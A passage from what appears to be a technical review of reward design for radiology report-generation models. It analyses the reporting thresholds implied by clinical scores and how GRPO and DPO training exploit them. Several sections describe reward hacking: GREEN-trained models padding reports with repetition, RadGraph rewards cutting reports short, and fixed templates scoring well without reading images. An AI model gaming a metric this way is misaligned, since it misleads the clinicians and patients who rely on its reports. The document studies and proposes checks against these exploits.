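Prevalence is a poor measure of harm, because a missed lung cancer is just as dangerous in a hospital where many other patients are ill. Hamamci and colleagues, however, argue that missed abnormalities are the greater risk where disease is rare and that over-reporting erodes trust where it is common. The threshold also depends on the list of labels, since adding 18 conditions that never occur to CT-RATE's existing 18 would halve it. The two useless reports score the same, but a fixed report that lists only the conditions with above-average prevalence can beat them both, because it gains on each of those conditions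 without anyone looking at a scan.

CRIMSON, the score with four severity tiers, by contrast favors leaving out an uncertain finding. Ranjit and colleagues used it only to test their finished model, never to train it, but it would be an obvious choice for a reward. Suppose a candidate report already contains one correct urgent finding, and the model can either state or omit a second. If the reference also has the second finding, stating it gives a score of 1 and omitting it gives 1/2. If the reference doesn't have it, stating it gives (1 − 1)/1, or 0, and omitting it gives 1. Stating the finding therefore gains 0.5 if the reference has it and loses 1 if not, so the model should state it only if the probability that the reference has it is above 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

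For a minor finding with a weight of 0.25, the possible gain is 0.2, the possible loss is 0.25, and the threshold is 0.56. In general, the threshold is $(1+w)/(2+w)$, which rises with severity because the score is divided by the reference report's total weight. A real finding adds to that total, which reduces the penalty for omitting it, while a hallucinated finding does not.

| Score | Situation | Threshold |
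|---|---|---|
| CRG | CT-RATE | 0.19 |
| RadHiera's severity term | Any condition | 0.33 |
| Plain error count | Any finding | 0.50 |
| CRIMSON, minor finding | Nothing else abnormal | 0.55 |
| CRIMSON, minor finding | One urgent finding already correct | 0.56 |
| CRIMSON, urgent finding | Nothing else abnormal | 0.60 |
| CRIMSON, urgent finding | One urgent finding already correct | 0.67 |

A CRIMSON-trained model would thus need more confidence to report a tension pneumothorax than a cervical rib, which is presumably unintended. The high thresholds make more sense for CRIMSON's original purpose. Baharoon and colleagues give a score of zero to a report that calls everything normal because they assume that a radiologist starts from such a template and edits it. A negative score means that the draft would probably take more work to correct than the template. Deleting a false finding may take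 as much effort as adding a missing one, but editing effort doesn't measure harm to the patient.

GREEN's threshold is $M/(2M+E)$, where $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E$ is the number of other significant errors in the report. For a report with three matched findings, the threshold is 0.50 if there are no other errors and 0.33 if there are three. GREEN therefore encourages more guessing in reports that already score poorly.

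### How training changes the threshold

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can override all these numbers. Suppose the reports in a group are identical except that some mention a nodule. Under RadHiera's term, mentioning it scores $2w$ more than omitting it if the reference report has the nodule (+1 against −1), and $w$ less if it does not (−1 against 0). The division makes both gaps the same size. For images that look alike to the model, training then rewards mentioning a real nodule only as strongly as it discourages inventing one, so the threshold becomes one half whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. In practice the reports also differ in other ways, so some of the intended asymmetry should remain. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, keeps all of it.

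Lowering the threshold for reporting a finding reduces omissions but adds hallucinated findings. Both errors can fall together only if the model gets better at distinguishing images with a finding from images without it. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), for example, a model filled in a checklist of 12 chest X-ray findings. The reward treated any unmentioned finding as absent, with no added penalty for leaving it out. A follow-up version subtracted up to a quarter of a point in proportion to the share of findings left unmentioned. The model then completed its checklists, but the study detected no improvement in its ability to distinguish the images.

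The trained checklists contained some information about the images, since the average true-positive rate rose from 28.7% to 40.4% while the false-positive rate rose less, from 27.0% to 30.8%. But in two runs the model marked an enlarged heart on every image, and it almost never marked the rarest findings. With a threshold, a model that can't tell the images apart would behave in roughly the same way, always stating the common findings and never the rare ones.

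Radiologists can also write "possible nodule", an option that the simple calculation leaves out. A hedge can prompt a second look without committing anyone to treatment, and it would be a sensible choice at middling probabilities. Automatic scores give it little value. RadMatch penalises a hedge both on a definite critical finding and on a finding that the reference report lacks. Leaving the finding out is an error only in the first case, so hedging never scores better than omission. When Corbière and colleagues added three hedged abnormal statements to each ReXVal candidate, RadMatch's error count rose by 2.3 on average. Penalising hedges this way is a good defence against padding, but as a reward it would teach a model to stop expressing doubt about the findings where doubt is most useful.

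### The clinical case on each side

The argument for penalising missed findings more heavily than invented ones is that they delay treatment. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) notes that emergency departments often miss a pneumothorax, which can then rapidly become a tension pneumothorax. With cancer the delay is longer. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* reports on 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds, England, whose family doctors had ordered a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The 17.7% whose X-ray was negative had a median time from X-ray to diagnosis of 204 days, compared with 43 days for the others.

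In the same study, 33.5% of patients with a negative X-ray were diagnosed at an early stage (I or II), compared with 29.8% of those with a positive one, so the delay did not visibly lead to later-stage diagnoses. But cancers that an X-ray fails to show are probably smaller or slower-growing to begin with, and the comparison can't show what would have happened if they had been caught at once. Some of these tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray, in which case no reader made an error.

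False findings lead to tests and treatment that the patient doesn't need. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI on chest X-rays, describes how a false nodule can lead to an extra CT scan, with its radiation, and a false pneumothorax to a chest tube. It also lists psychological stress as a harm. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, most of the 991 internists surveyed had seen an incidental finding set off a series of tests that led to nothing clinically important but still caused harm. Those findings were mostly real, if unimportant, and a finding with no support in the images has even less chance of helping the patient.

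False findings also reduce radiologists' trust. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used a program that flags bleeding on head CT. Only 18.5% thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 30.8% agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. Half trusted the program when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. An alert about a bleed that the radiologist has overlooked contradicts that impression, so false alarms may indirectly cause omissions by leading radiologists to dismiss true alerts. The survey measured opinions, not behaviour, and the program raises alerts instead of writing reports, so a report-writing model may not have quite the same effect.

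The problem grows when most patients are healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three programs with radiologists on health-screening X-rays. The programs found more of the suspected cancers but produced 0.065 to 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the human first readers. At the programs' lowest rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 people would have 650 false positives to sort out, instead of 20 with human first readers.

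### One ratio cannot fit every finding

People weigh the two errors very differently depending on the disease. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and hospital staff to choose between two versions of a CT scan that screens for bowel cancer. One version had a sensitivity 10 percentage points higher but gave more false positives, each of which would mean an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only 6 to find one more polyp. Those ratios would justify reporting a possible cancer at a probability of about 0.04% and a possible polyp at about 14%.

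Patients and professionals also gave different answers. For cancer, the median was 4,250 false positives among patients and 1,250 among professionals, and 27 of the 72 patients would set no limit.

These figures should not be used directly in a reward. Participants saw their options partly as percentages, and they accepted a 45-point drop in specificity for cancer and a 15-point drop for polyps, a ratio of only three to one. The ratio of 2,250 to 6 is much larger because the study assumed that cancer was 125 times rarer than polyps, so finding each extra cancer meant screening far more healthy people. Participants were also told that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, the 2,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would cause four or five perforations, and it is not clear that many participants considered this when they answered.

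The harm from each kind of error also depends on who reads the draft first. If a radiologist checks every draft, they can look at the image and reject a hallucinated finding, but nothing in the draft directs them to an omitted one. That favours a low threshold for reporting findings, unless false findings become so frequent that the radiologist stops checking them. If the draft goes straight to the treating doctor, nobody removes the false findings, so each one does more harm.

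One response is to let the user choose. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, built a chest X-ray model with an adjustable setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the model's stated findings that are in the reference report, and recall is the share of the reference report's findings that the model states. The clinical part of the reward is

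$$R = \lambda \cdot \text{precision} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{recall}$$

During training, the method draws a random $\lambda$ for each example, uses it in the reward and feeds it into the layers that generate the text. The model learns to write at every setting of $\lambda$, so a hospital can change the setting later without retraining. Chen and colleagues suggest high recall for screening and high precision for confirming a diagnosis.

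On MIMIC-CXR, precision rose and recall fell as $\lambda$ increased, as intended. The F1 score peaked at $\lambda = 0.3$, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. The strongest earlier method in the comparison had a precision of 0.549 and a recall of 0.468. At $\lambda = 0$ the clinical reward does not penalize hallucinated findings, so the threshold is zero and only the other parts of the training, which reward wording similar to the reference report, discourage the model from adding findings.

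An adjustable setting like this fits the advice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which argues that no model can do best at every threshold unless it is told which one applies. But a single $\lambda$ applies to all 14 findings that the reward checks, so a hospital that lowers it to catch more pneumothoraces will also get more false reports of enlarged hearts. A separate $\lambda$ for each severity tier would be a natural next step, and would need a reward that scores each tier separately.

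### Comparison with a normal template

The trade-off between the two errors also explains why many models do worse than a fixed normal report used for every patient. Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to score 10 chest X-ray models on three datasets and 13 CT models on four. Their baseline was a normal template, assembled from common normal reports in each dataset's training data. The template omits nearly every abnormality but contains almost no hallucinated findings. A model beats it only if the significant findings it recovers outnumber those it adds without support from the reference report.

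The table compares the template with the model that had the fewest significant errors on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Report | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated | Significant errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
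| | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | Normal template | 2.39 | 0.00 | 2.39 |
| | CT-CHAT | 2.26 | 0.37 | 2.63 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| AMOS-MM (abdominal and pelvic CT) | Normal template | 2.41 | 0.00 | 2.41 |
| | NV-Reason-CT | 2.24 | 0.55 | 2.79 |

On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten models beat the template and the other seven did worse. The results were much poorer on CT, where 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset were statistically worse than the template, one was level with it and two beat it, both on CT-RATE. Training on the dataset helped, since all 27 runs on datasets that the model had not trained on did worse than the template.

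An error count treats a missed finding and an invented one as equal, so a model raises its expected count whenever it states a finding that is more likely to be wrong than right. The CT models did this often. On the two abdominal datasets, none of them got more than 40% of its significant claims right.

Some of the false claims evidently had nothing to do with the image. Merlin, a CT model, reported a hysterectomy (surgical removal of the uterus) in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies. It also reported one in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate, and who were therefore male. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the CT-RATE patients who had it according to the reference report and in 49% of those who did not. NV-Reason-CT's figures were 47% and 11%, so its output depended on the scan. Supervised fine-tuning may be partly responsible for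 the false claims, because it teaches a model to reproduce common report phrases without setting a threshold for when to use them.

The ranking depends on how much a false finding counts. Corbière and colleagues recalculated the CT results with different penalties for unsupported claims, keeping the penalty for a missed finding at 1.

| Penalty for an unsupported claim | Implied reporting threshold | CT runs that beat the template (of 41) |
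|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

Even if four false findings were no worse than one omission, 28 of the 41 runs would fail to beat the template. Seven could not beat it at any penalty, because they missed at least as much as the template did and also added false findings. So the weakness of most of these models doesn't depend on a particular view of how harmful a false finding is relative to an omission.

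Other scores differ sharply on the template. GREEN ranks it above every model on three of the four CT datasets, while CheXbert F1, which gives no credit for normal findings, ranks it last on both chest CT datasets. A model trained on a reward that rates the template highly could raise its score by learning to call every patient normal, while a score that gives the template nothing may favour a model that guesses.

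Despite its success, the template is not a useful report, because relying on it would mean sending home every patient with a tension pneumothorax. RadMatch counts that omission the same as any other significant error. A draft that beats the template may still not save a radiologist any time. Corbière and colleagues say measuring that would require a study of radiologists at work.

### When the reference report is wrong

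All of these thresholds concern the probability that the reference report contains a finding, not the probability that the patient has it, so a real finding that the radiologist overlooked still counts as hallucinated. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) therefore calls such results "automated report-label discordance" rather than "hallucination". The audit adds that a mismatch can also occur because the radiologist worded a finding uncertainly or the extraction software missed an unusual phrase.

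Reference reports sometimes omit findings. *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* cites rates of 0.8% to 5% for missed findings in everyday practice. Most are discovered only at a follow-up examination, and the correction usually appears in the later report. A dataset built from hospital archives will therefore keep the original report without the finding.

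These omissions raise the threshold that a model faces. If radiologists leave out a share $m$ of the real findings of some kind, and never invent any, then a finding that is present with probability $p$ is in the reference report with probability $p(1-m)$. For a reward with threshold $t$, stating it pays only when

$$p > \frac{t}{1-m}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 0.63 to report a finding if radiologists miss 20% of such findings. If they miss half, it needs to be certain, and if they miss more than half, reporting never raises its expected reward. Such a reward would train a model to leave out the subtle findings where it could help radiologists most. Early pancreatic cancer may be one of them, since many tumours were visible before diagnosis on the CT scans that Hoogenboom and colleagues reviewed.

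To check whether errors of this kind could explain why the CT models lost to the template, Corbière and colleagues calculated what share of a model's unsupported significant claims would have to be acceptable for the most favourable run on each dataset to tie with the template. The share was 3% on Merlin-CT, 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM. If the claims were true findings that the radiologist had missed, about half that share would be enough, because the template would have missed the same findings and its own error count would rise.

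On AMOS-MM, that still means about 0.19 missed findings per report, or roughly one for every five reports, and the model would have to have caught all of them. On CTRG-Chest, it means about one for every seven reports. Both rates are well above the 6% of on-call CT reports in which the Pondicherry and German studies found a clinically significant discrepancy, so reference errors probably don't explain the result on these two datasets. They could easily explain it on Merlin-CT, because the best model there was already level with the template.

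The reference reports' comparisons with earlier scans had little effect on the results. None of the models received those scans, yet RadMatch could count a significant error when the reference report called a finding new and the model did not. Removing these errors lowered the counts by at most 0.11 per report and changed one CT result, putting nnFoundationViT slightly ahead of the template on Merlin-CT.

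A designer who knows how often radiologists miss a certain finding could compensate by lowering the penalty for stating it. If the references omit 20% of true cases and the model should report the finding once its true probability reaches 0.3, the reward's threshold should be 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The designer would need to estimate the miss rate $m$ for each kind of finding, which is impossible from reference reports alone. Radiologists would have to recheck the images for a sample of the model's unsupported claims and count how many are real.

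## What happens when models are trained on clinical scores

When GRPO uses a clinical score as the reward, a program scores each report the model samples against the reference report, and the update makes the model more likely to produce the reports that scored best.

The model receives the image but not the reference report. The scoring program then compares the model's report with the reference report, without checking either against the image. A model can therefore raise its reward by reading images better, or by adopting writing habits that score well whatever the image shows.

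The update rule can itself favour some report lengths over others. In the formulas Du and colleagues and Gundersen and colleagues give, GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each report. If two reports have equal advantages, a token in a 200-word report gets about half the weight of a token in a 100-word report, so a long bad report is penalised less per token than a short one. Ranjit and colleagues trained CARE-X with a variant called DAPO, which gives every token the same weight regardless of report length.

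### Training on severity

RadHiera's reward adds two terms to a base reward for wording and clinical content. The severity term is the severity-weighted score for the impression's diagnoses. The consistency term is 1 if every condition in the impression also appears in the model's own findings section, and 0 otherwise. An impression that names no condition always earns the full consistency reward, so that term alone favours vague impressions. The severity term counteracts this by penalising omissions.

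Du and colleagues started from a general three-billion-parameter model and trained it with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. They tested it on MIMIC-CXR, two other public chest X-ray datasets and a private set of 12,000 carotid ultrasound studies. The model had the highest diagnostic F1 on all four datasets. On MIMIC-CXR it reached 0.394, compared with 0.376 for MedVersa, the next best model. They also retrained it on MIMIC-CXR with parts of the reward removed.

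| Training | Diagnostic F1 | Consistency | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.332 | 0.747 | 0.241 |
| Base reward | 0.368 | 0.772 | 0.255 |
| Base and consistency | 0.368 | 0.789 | 0.261 |
| Base and severity | 0.359 | 0.821 | 0.274 |
| All three | 0.394 | 0.851 | 0.282 |

Neither the severity term nor the consistency term raised F1 on its own, but together they raised it by 0.026. Removing the severity term from the full reward lowers F1 from 0.394 to 0.368, while adding it to the base reward without the consistency term gives 0.359, slightly below the base reward alone. Du and colleagues call the two terms complementary, which may be right. The severity term also raised consistency more than the consistency term did (0.049 against 0.017), which is surprising given their formulas. The table has no confidence intervals, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

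Even a reliable gain would not show that the weights matter, because the paper doesn't test a version of the severity term that weights every condition equally. The improvement could come from scoring the impression's diagnoses, regardless of how they are weighted. The paper also doesn't give the weights as numbers. It did not measure missed critical findings separately, so its claim that the reward reduces them is untested. F1 counts a missed pneumothorax like any other missed label, and it is not an independent test because it relies on CheXbert, the labelling program that also supplies the consistency reward.

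The most direct use of severity penalties in 2026 is in a model that answers questions and writes no reports. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, trained MedScope-4B to answer questions such as whether an image shows a polyp. The images came from colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. The model can also refer the case, which means declining to decide. The team chose these rewards itself, without a survey of clinicians:

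| Answer | Ordinary finding present | Critical finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Present" | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| "Absent" | −2 | −4 | +1 |
| Refer | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Ignoring a bonus for marking the right place on the image, these numbers lead to a sensible policy. If $p$ is the probability that the finding is present, "present" earns $3p-2$ on average, referral earns $0.5-0.8p$, and "absent" earns $1-3p$ for an ordinary finding or $1-5p$ for a critical one. The best answer for an ordinary finding is "absent" below a probability of 23%, referral from 23% to 66%, and "present" above that. For a critical finding, the heavier penalty for a wrong "absent" lowers the threshold for referral to 12%, so more cases are referred, while the threshold for "present" stays at 66%.

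The heavier penalty may have had no effect on training, though. After supervised training, the model answered each question several times, and the team fine-tuned it on its own highest-scoring answers. If they picked the best answer for each image, doubling the penalty changed nothing, because a severity weight can affect this kind of selection only by changing which answer scores highest. When a critical finding is present, "present" scores highest, referral second and "absent" last, whether "absent" loses 2 points or 4.

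MedScope-4B learned to avoid false findings by training partly on images from which software had erased the lesion. On 219 such test images, it still reported the erased lesion in 9.6%, while nine commercial models did so in 41.1% to 61.6%. It recognised real lesions about as well as they did. On new datasets from other sources, however, it was right on only 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. A heavy penalty for missed critical findings should not make a model better at avoiding false findings but worse at recognising real lesions. The experiments tested the effect of the erased images but not of the penalties, so they can't show what the penalties contributed. In August 2026, Ranjit and colleagues still listed severity-weighted rewards for report generation as an open problem.

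### Rewards that shorten reports

In December 2025, Gundersen and colleagues compared four rewards on the same chest X-ray model, RadVLM. One was GLEU, a variant of BLEU that takes the lower of precision and recall over short word sequences. In the table, micro F1 pools all 14 CheXbert labels, while macro F1 averages the labels' separate F1 scores, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. All scores except RadCliQ are percentages.

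| Reward | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |

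Three of the rewards improved every score. Rewarding RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and worsened every score except RadGraph F1, which the other three rewards raised further. This comparison is slightly unfair because the reward used a strict version of RadGraph F1 and the table reports a more lenient one. In the strict version, a term such as "effusion" counts only if its relations to other terms, such as "small" and "left", match too.

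The formula explains how cutting text can pay. If the candidate report has $n$ terms, the reference report has $m$, and $k$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

Suppose the model's report and the reference report each have 20 terms, and 4 match. F1 is 8/40, or 0.20. If the model leaves out 12 of its terms that don't match, F1 rises to 8/28, or 0.29, although its report contains no more correct information.

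F1 can favour longer reports. An extra term raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1, so at an F1 of 0.20 the chance only has to exceed 10%. But under the strict version of F1, many descriptive terms probably fall below that threshold, while stock sentences such as "No pneumothorax" often match in full. Training may also have stuck at a poor solution, because deleting doubtful words raises the score immediately, whereas learning to describe an effusion correctly takes many more steps.

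Training on RadCliQ shortened the reports by only 17%, even though RadGraph F1 is one of its components, presumably because its other components fall when a report leaves out too much. Qwen3-VL, a general model with no radiology training, initially wrote long reports. The same reward shortened them, which was an improvement.

### Rewards that lengthen reports

GREEN had the opposite effect in earlier work. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, trained two chest X-ray models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which learn from pairs of reports. For each image, the model wrote four reports. GREEN scored them against the reference report, and the best and worst became a pair. DPO then minimised

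$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen report, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is its starting version. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the chosen report becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. It does not depend on the size of the gap between their scores.

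Reports from the first model, CheXagent, averaged 55.8 words before this training, and the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. In the DPO run with the best GREEN score on validation data, the average rose to 140.2 words, 2.5 times the original length. The team read the new reports and found that most of the extra text was repetition. The chosen and rejected reports in the training pairs differed in average length by only 6.9%, so DPO seems to have greatly amplified a small length bias.

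GREEN divides the number of matched findings by that number plus the number of significant errors, so a report with three matches and one error scores 0.75. If the report repeats its three matched findings and GREEN's language model counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86, because repetition adds no errors and the formula has no term for report length. RadGraph F1 penalizes every unmatched term through $n$. A model can therefore raise RadGraph F1 by dropping doubtful statements and raise GREEN by repeating safe ones.

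To remove the second shortcut, Hein and colleagues changed the score for any candidate report longer than the reference, dividing its GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the reference's. If the original report in the example was as long as the reference, doubling it now lowers its score from 0.75 to 0.43. They did not have the computing budget to retrain on this version, so they used it only to choose among finished runs. That alone brought the DPO reports down to 68.7 words, so much of the exploit had come from choosing the winning run by its GREEN score. A variant of DPO with a built-in length correction still doubled the length when they chose the run by plain GREEN, but left it almost unchanged when they used the corrected score.

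The second model, CheXagent-2, went from 46.8 words to 60.9. It started well below the radiologists' average, so the increase may have corrected a fault and does not by itself prove reward hacking.

GREEN tracks radiologists' error counts more closely than BERTScore does, but it was not clearly the better source of training preferences. With the method that worked best for CheXagent, training on BERTScore preferences raised the model's average across four CheXbert F1 scores from 47.9 to 54.6, while training on GREEN preferences raised it to 51.7. GREEN did better for CheXagent-2, which started at 55.1 and ended at 56.4 with GREEN and 55.0 with BERTScore. A radiologist's reading of three cases also seemed to favour GREEN. Hein and colleagues suggest that CheXagent over-optimised GREEN. If so, a score can be the better measure of finished reports and still be the worse reward, because training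 exploits its weaknesses.

### Limits on length

Newer rewards often contain a length term, but its effect depends on the other terms in the reward. In *DobicVLM* (2026), a chest X-ray report loses reward when its length falls outside 80 to 450. Length makes up only 5% of the total weight, while correct headings make up 30%, mentions of a list of anatomical structures another 30%, and overlap with the wording of the reference impression 35%. A fixed normal template with the right headings, structures and length would therefore earn at least 65% of the maximum reward for every patient, regardless of the reference report.

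*Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) penalises reports that are shorter than the reference and caps the bonus for medical keywords. For CT, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) combines a soft length penalty with an F1 score for a list of findings, which the model writes separately from its report. Its reward checks the report's headings and layout but not the clinical content of the prose, so a model could list the right findings and describe them wrongly in the report without losing any reward.

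Scoring the match in both directions also helps. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde et al., 2026) turns each sentence of a chest X-ray report into a vector. One version of its reward finds the closest reference sentence for every generated sentence and the closest generated sentence for every reference sentence, then averages the distances. Omissions and unsupported sentences both lower the reward, but a model can still raise it by padding the report. If two generated sentences lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from their nearest matches, the average is 0.30, and adding a paraphrase of the first at 0.1 reduces it to 0.23. The other version uses the largest distance in either direction, which padding can't improve, but one odd sentence then decides the whole reward.

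An error count avoids the problem more simply. Corbière and colleagues point out that padding cannot improve a RadMatch score, because correct statements add nothing to it. But repetition would not worsen the score either, so a reward based on RadMatch might still need a mild length penalty to keep reports readable.

### What a held-out score can show

One test for reward hacking is to score the trained model with a measure not used in its training. If the model has only learned to exploit its reward, that score should not improve. Ranjit and colleagues used BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN together as the reward for CARE-X's reports, then tested the trained model with two measures outside the reward, CRIMSON and RaTEScore. RaTEScore compares the medical terms in two reports.

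| Dataset | RaTEScore before and after reinforcement learning | CRIMSON after reinforcement learning | CRIMSON, best of three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.584 → 0.607 | 0.236 | 0.170 |
| IU-Xray | 0.589 → 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.623 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.541 → 0.579 | 0.266 | 0.111 |
| ReXGradient | 0.618 → 0.653 | 0.448 | 0.382 |

The CRIMSON results don't show that reinforcement learning improved clinical quality, although Ranjit and colleagues present them as independent confirmation that it did. Only the final model has a CRIMSON score, because CRIMSON became available after the team had submitted the supervised version to the public leaderboard that calculates the scores. CARE-X's lead over other teams' models could come from its training data, architecture or supervised training.

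RaTEScore is better evidence, since it covers both versions and rose on all four datasets. Like RadGraph, it extracts terms, so part of the rise may reflect the reward. A third measure outside the reward, based on CheXbert's internal representation of a report, rose on three datasets but fell from 0.448 to 0.418 on CheXpert Plus, while all three reward scores went up. A held-out score is most useful when it differs from the reward scores in this way, because researchers then know where to look.

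CRIMSON and GREEN also both treat the reference report as the truth and rely on a language model to find the differences. If CARE-X learned to leave out subtle nodules because radiologists often do, the omissions would not lower either score. If the language models behind both scores undercount omissions, neither score would reveal a model that omits too much.

GREEN and CRIMSON differ in ways that could expose other exploits. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so padding a report with correct normal statements can raise its GREEN score but not its CRIMSON score. On IU-Xray, MedGemma scored much higher than CARE-X on GREEN (0.724 against 0.630) but lower on CRIMSON (0.524 against 0.666). CARE-X's strong CRIMSON results make it unlikely that its performance comes from normal statements alone.

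A CRIMSON score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Under Baharoon and colleagues' formula, a template that reports every patient as normal scores 1 when the reference report has no abnormality with nonzero weight, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is therefore the share of patients in the test set without such an abnormality. If that share were two-thirds in IU-Xray, the template would match CARE-X's 0.666 without using any images. Ranjit and colleagues do not report the template's score.

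Held-out scores can have the same weaknesses as rewards. In the RadVLM comparison, none of the four rewards included GREEN, and the runs trained on GLEU and BERTScore had the highest GREEN scores. They also produced the longest reports, and Gundersen and colleagues accept that length may explain part of the advantage of these runs.

### Average gains and high-risk losses

None of these scores measures whether a model became safer for the sickest patients. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found that average performance and performance on high-risk cases can move in opposite directions. They gave MedGemma an incomplete description, without images, of a simulated patient with chest or abdominal symptoms. The model asked about individual findings and then chose an action, such as admission or emergency treatment. The reward was the value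 of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

After GRPO, the average value on 60 held-out cases rose from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but on high-risk cases it fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model had learned to ask 1.8 questions per case instead of 2.5, while the best possible policy asked about 3.9. Asking fewer questions saved a little on every case but led to worse results in emergencies, where the decision had to rest on several findings.

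Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the size of the fall means little. But when high-risk cases are rare, an average can hide losses on them. Here, a fall of 0.062 on two cases lowers the average over all 60 by only 0.002, which is more than offset by an average gain of 0.037 on the other 58. The reward for the same action already differed between mild and severe conditions, but this did not prevent the loss.

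The researchers did one training run for each of the other two tasks. For medication refills, GRPO after supervised training raised the average from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered the value on seven high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. For blood thinner doses, the value on six patients at high risk of clots rose from 0.396 to 0.627. The model asked half as many questions in that task, and Murphy and Saenz attribute the gain to more aggressive treatment rather than better assessment. In the first task, an additional reward for questions that narrowed down the patient's condition raised the average to 0.313 and kept the high-risk value near its starting level, at 0.157.

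Rare findings pose a further problem for GRPO. In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk case from the supervised training data. The model then never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no example of it to reinforce. A chest X-ray model can have nearly the same problem. If it mentions a tension pneumothorax in 2% of its reports on patients who have one, a group of eight reports contains at least one mention 15% of the time, and a group of four only 8%. In the other groups, every report omits the finding, so a severity weight of any size cancels out. On CT, *Astra* (2026) found that GRPO improved clinical scores on seven datasets, but training was difficult where the diagnoses in the reports varied little. The paper suggests that such reports gave too little reward signal.

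Chest X-ray results show hints of the same divergence. When Gundersen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on RadCliQ, its micro F1 rose by 12.1 points and its macro F1 by only 1.9, so most of the gain came from common conditions. CARE-X's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 90.8% to 94.0% overall but fell from 76.0% to 74.9% on those about measurements and geometry. Neither result measures severity, since a finding's rarity doesn't determine how dangerous it is.

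### Results by severity tier

These cases are a reason to report errors separately for each severity tier. Suppose training reduces a model's minor significant errors from 900 to 800 per thousand reports but raises its critical errors from 20 to 40. The total falls by 9%, even though the number of patients in immediate danger doubles. A severity-weighted total would rise only if a critical error counted more than five times as much as a minor one. Separate counts would show the increase in critical errors without requiring agreement on a weight.

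Each tier also needs separate figures for omissions and hallucinated findings, because a model can reduce either by increasing the other. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) does part of this for ultrasound reports. It gives important findings up to three times the weight of optional ones and publishes separate scores for missed, wrong and unsupported findings. RadMatch's stored records allow the full breakdown by tier. For critical and urgent findings alone, Corbière and colleagues define the share of reference findings that a report conveys and the share of the report's findings that the reference supports.

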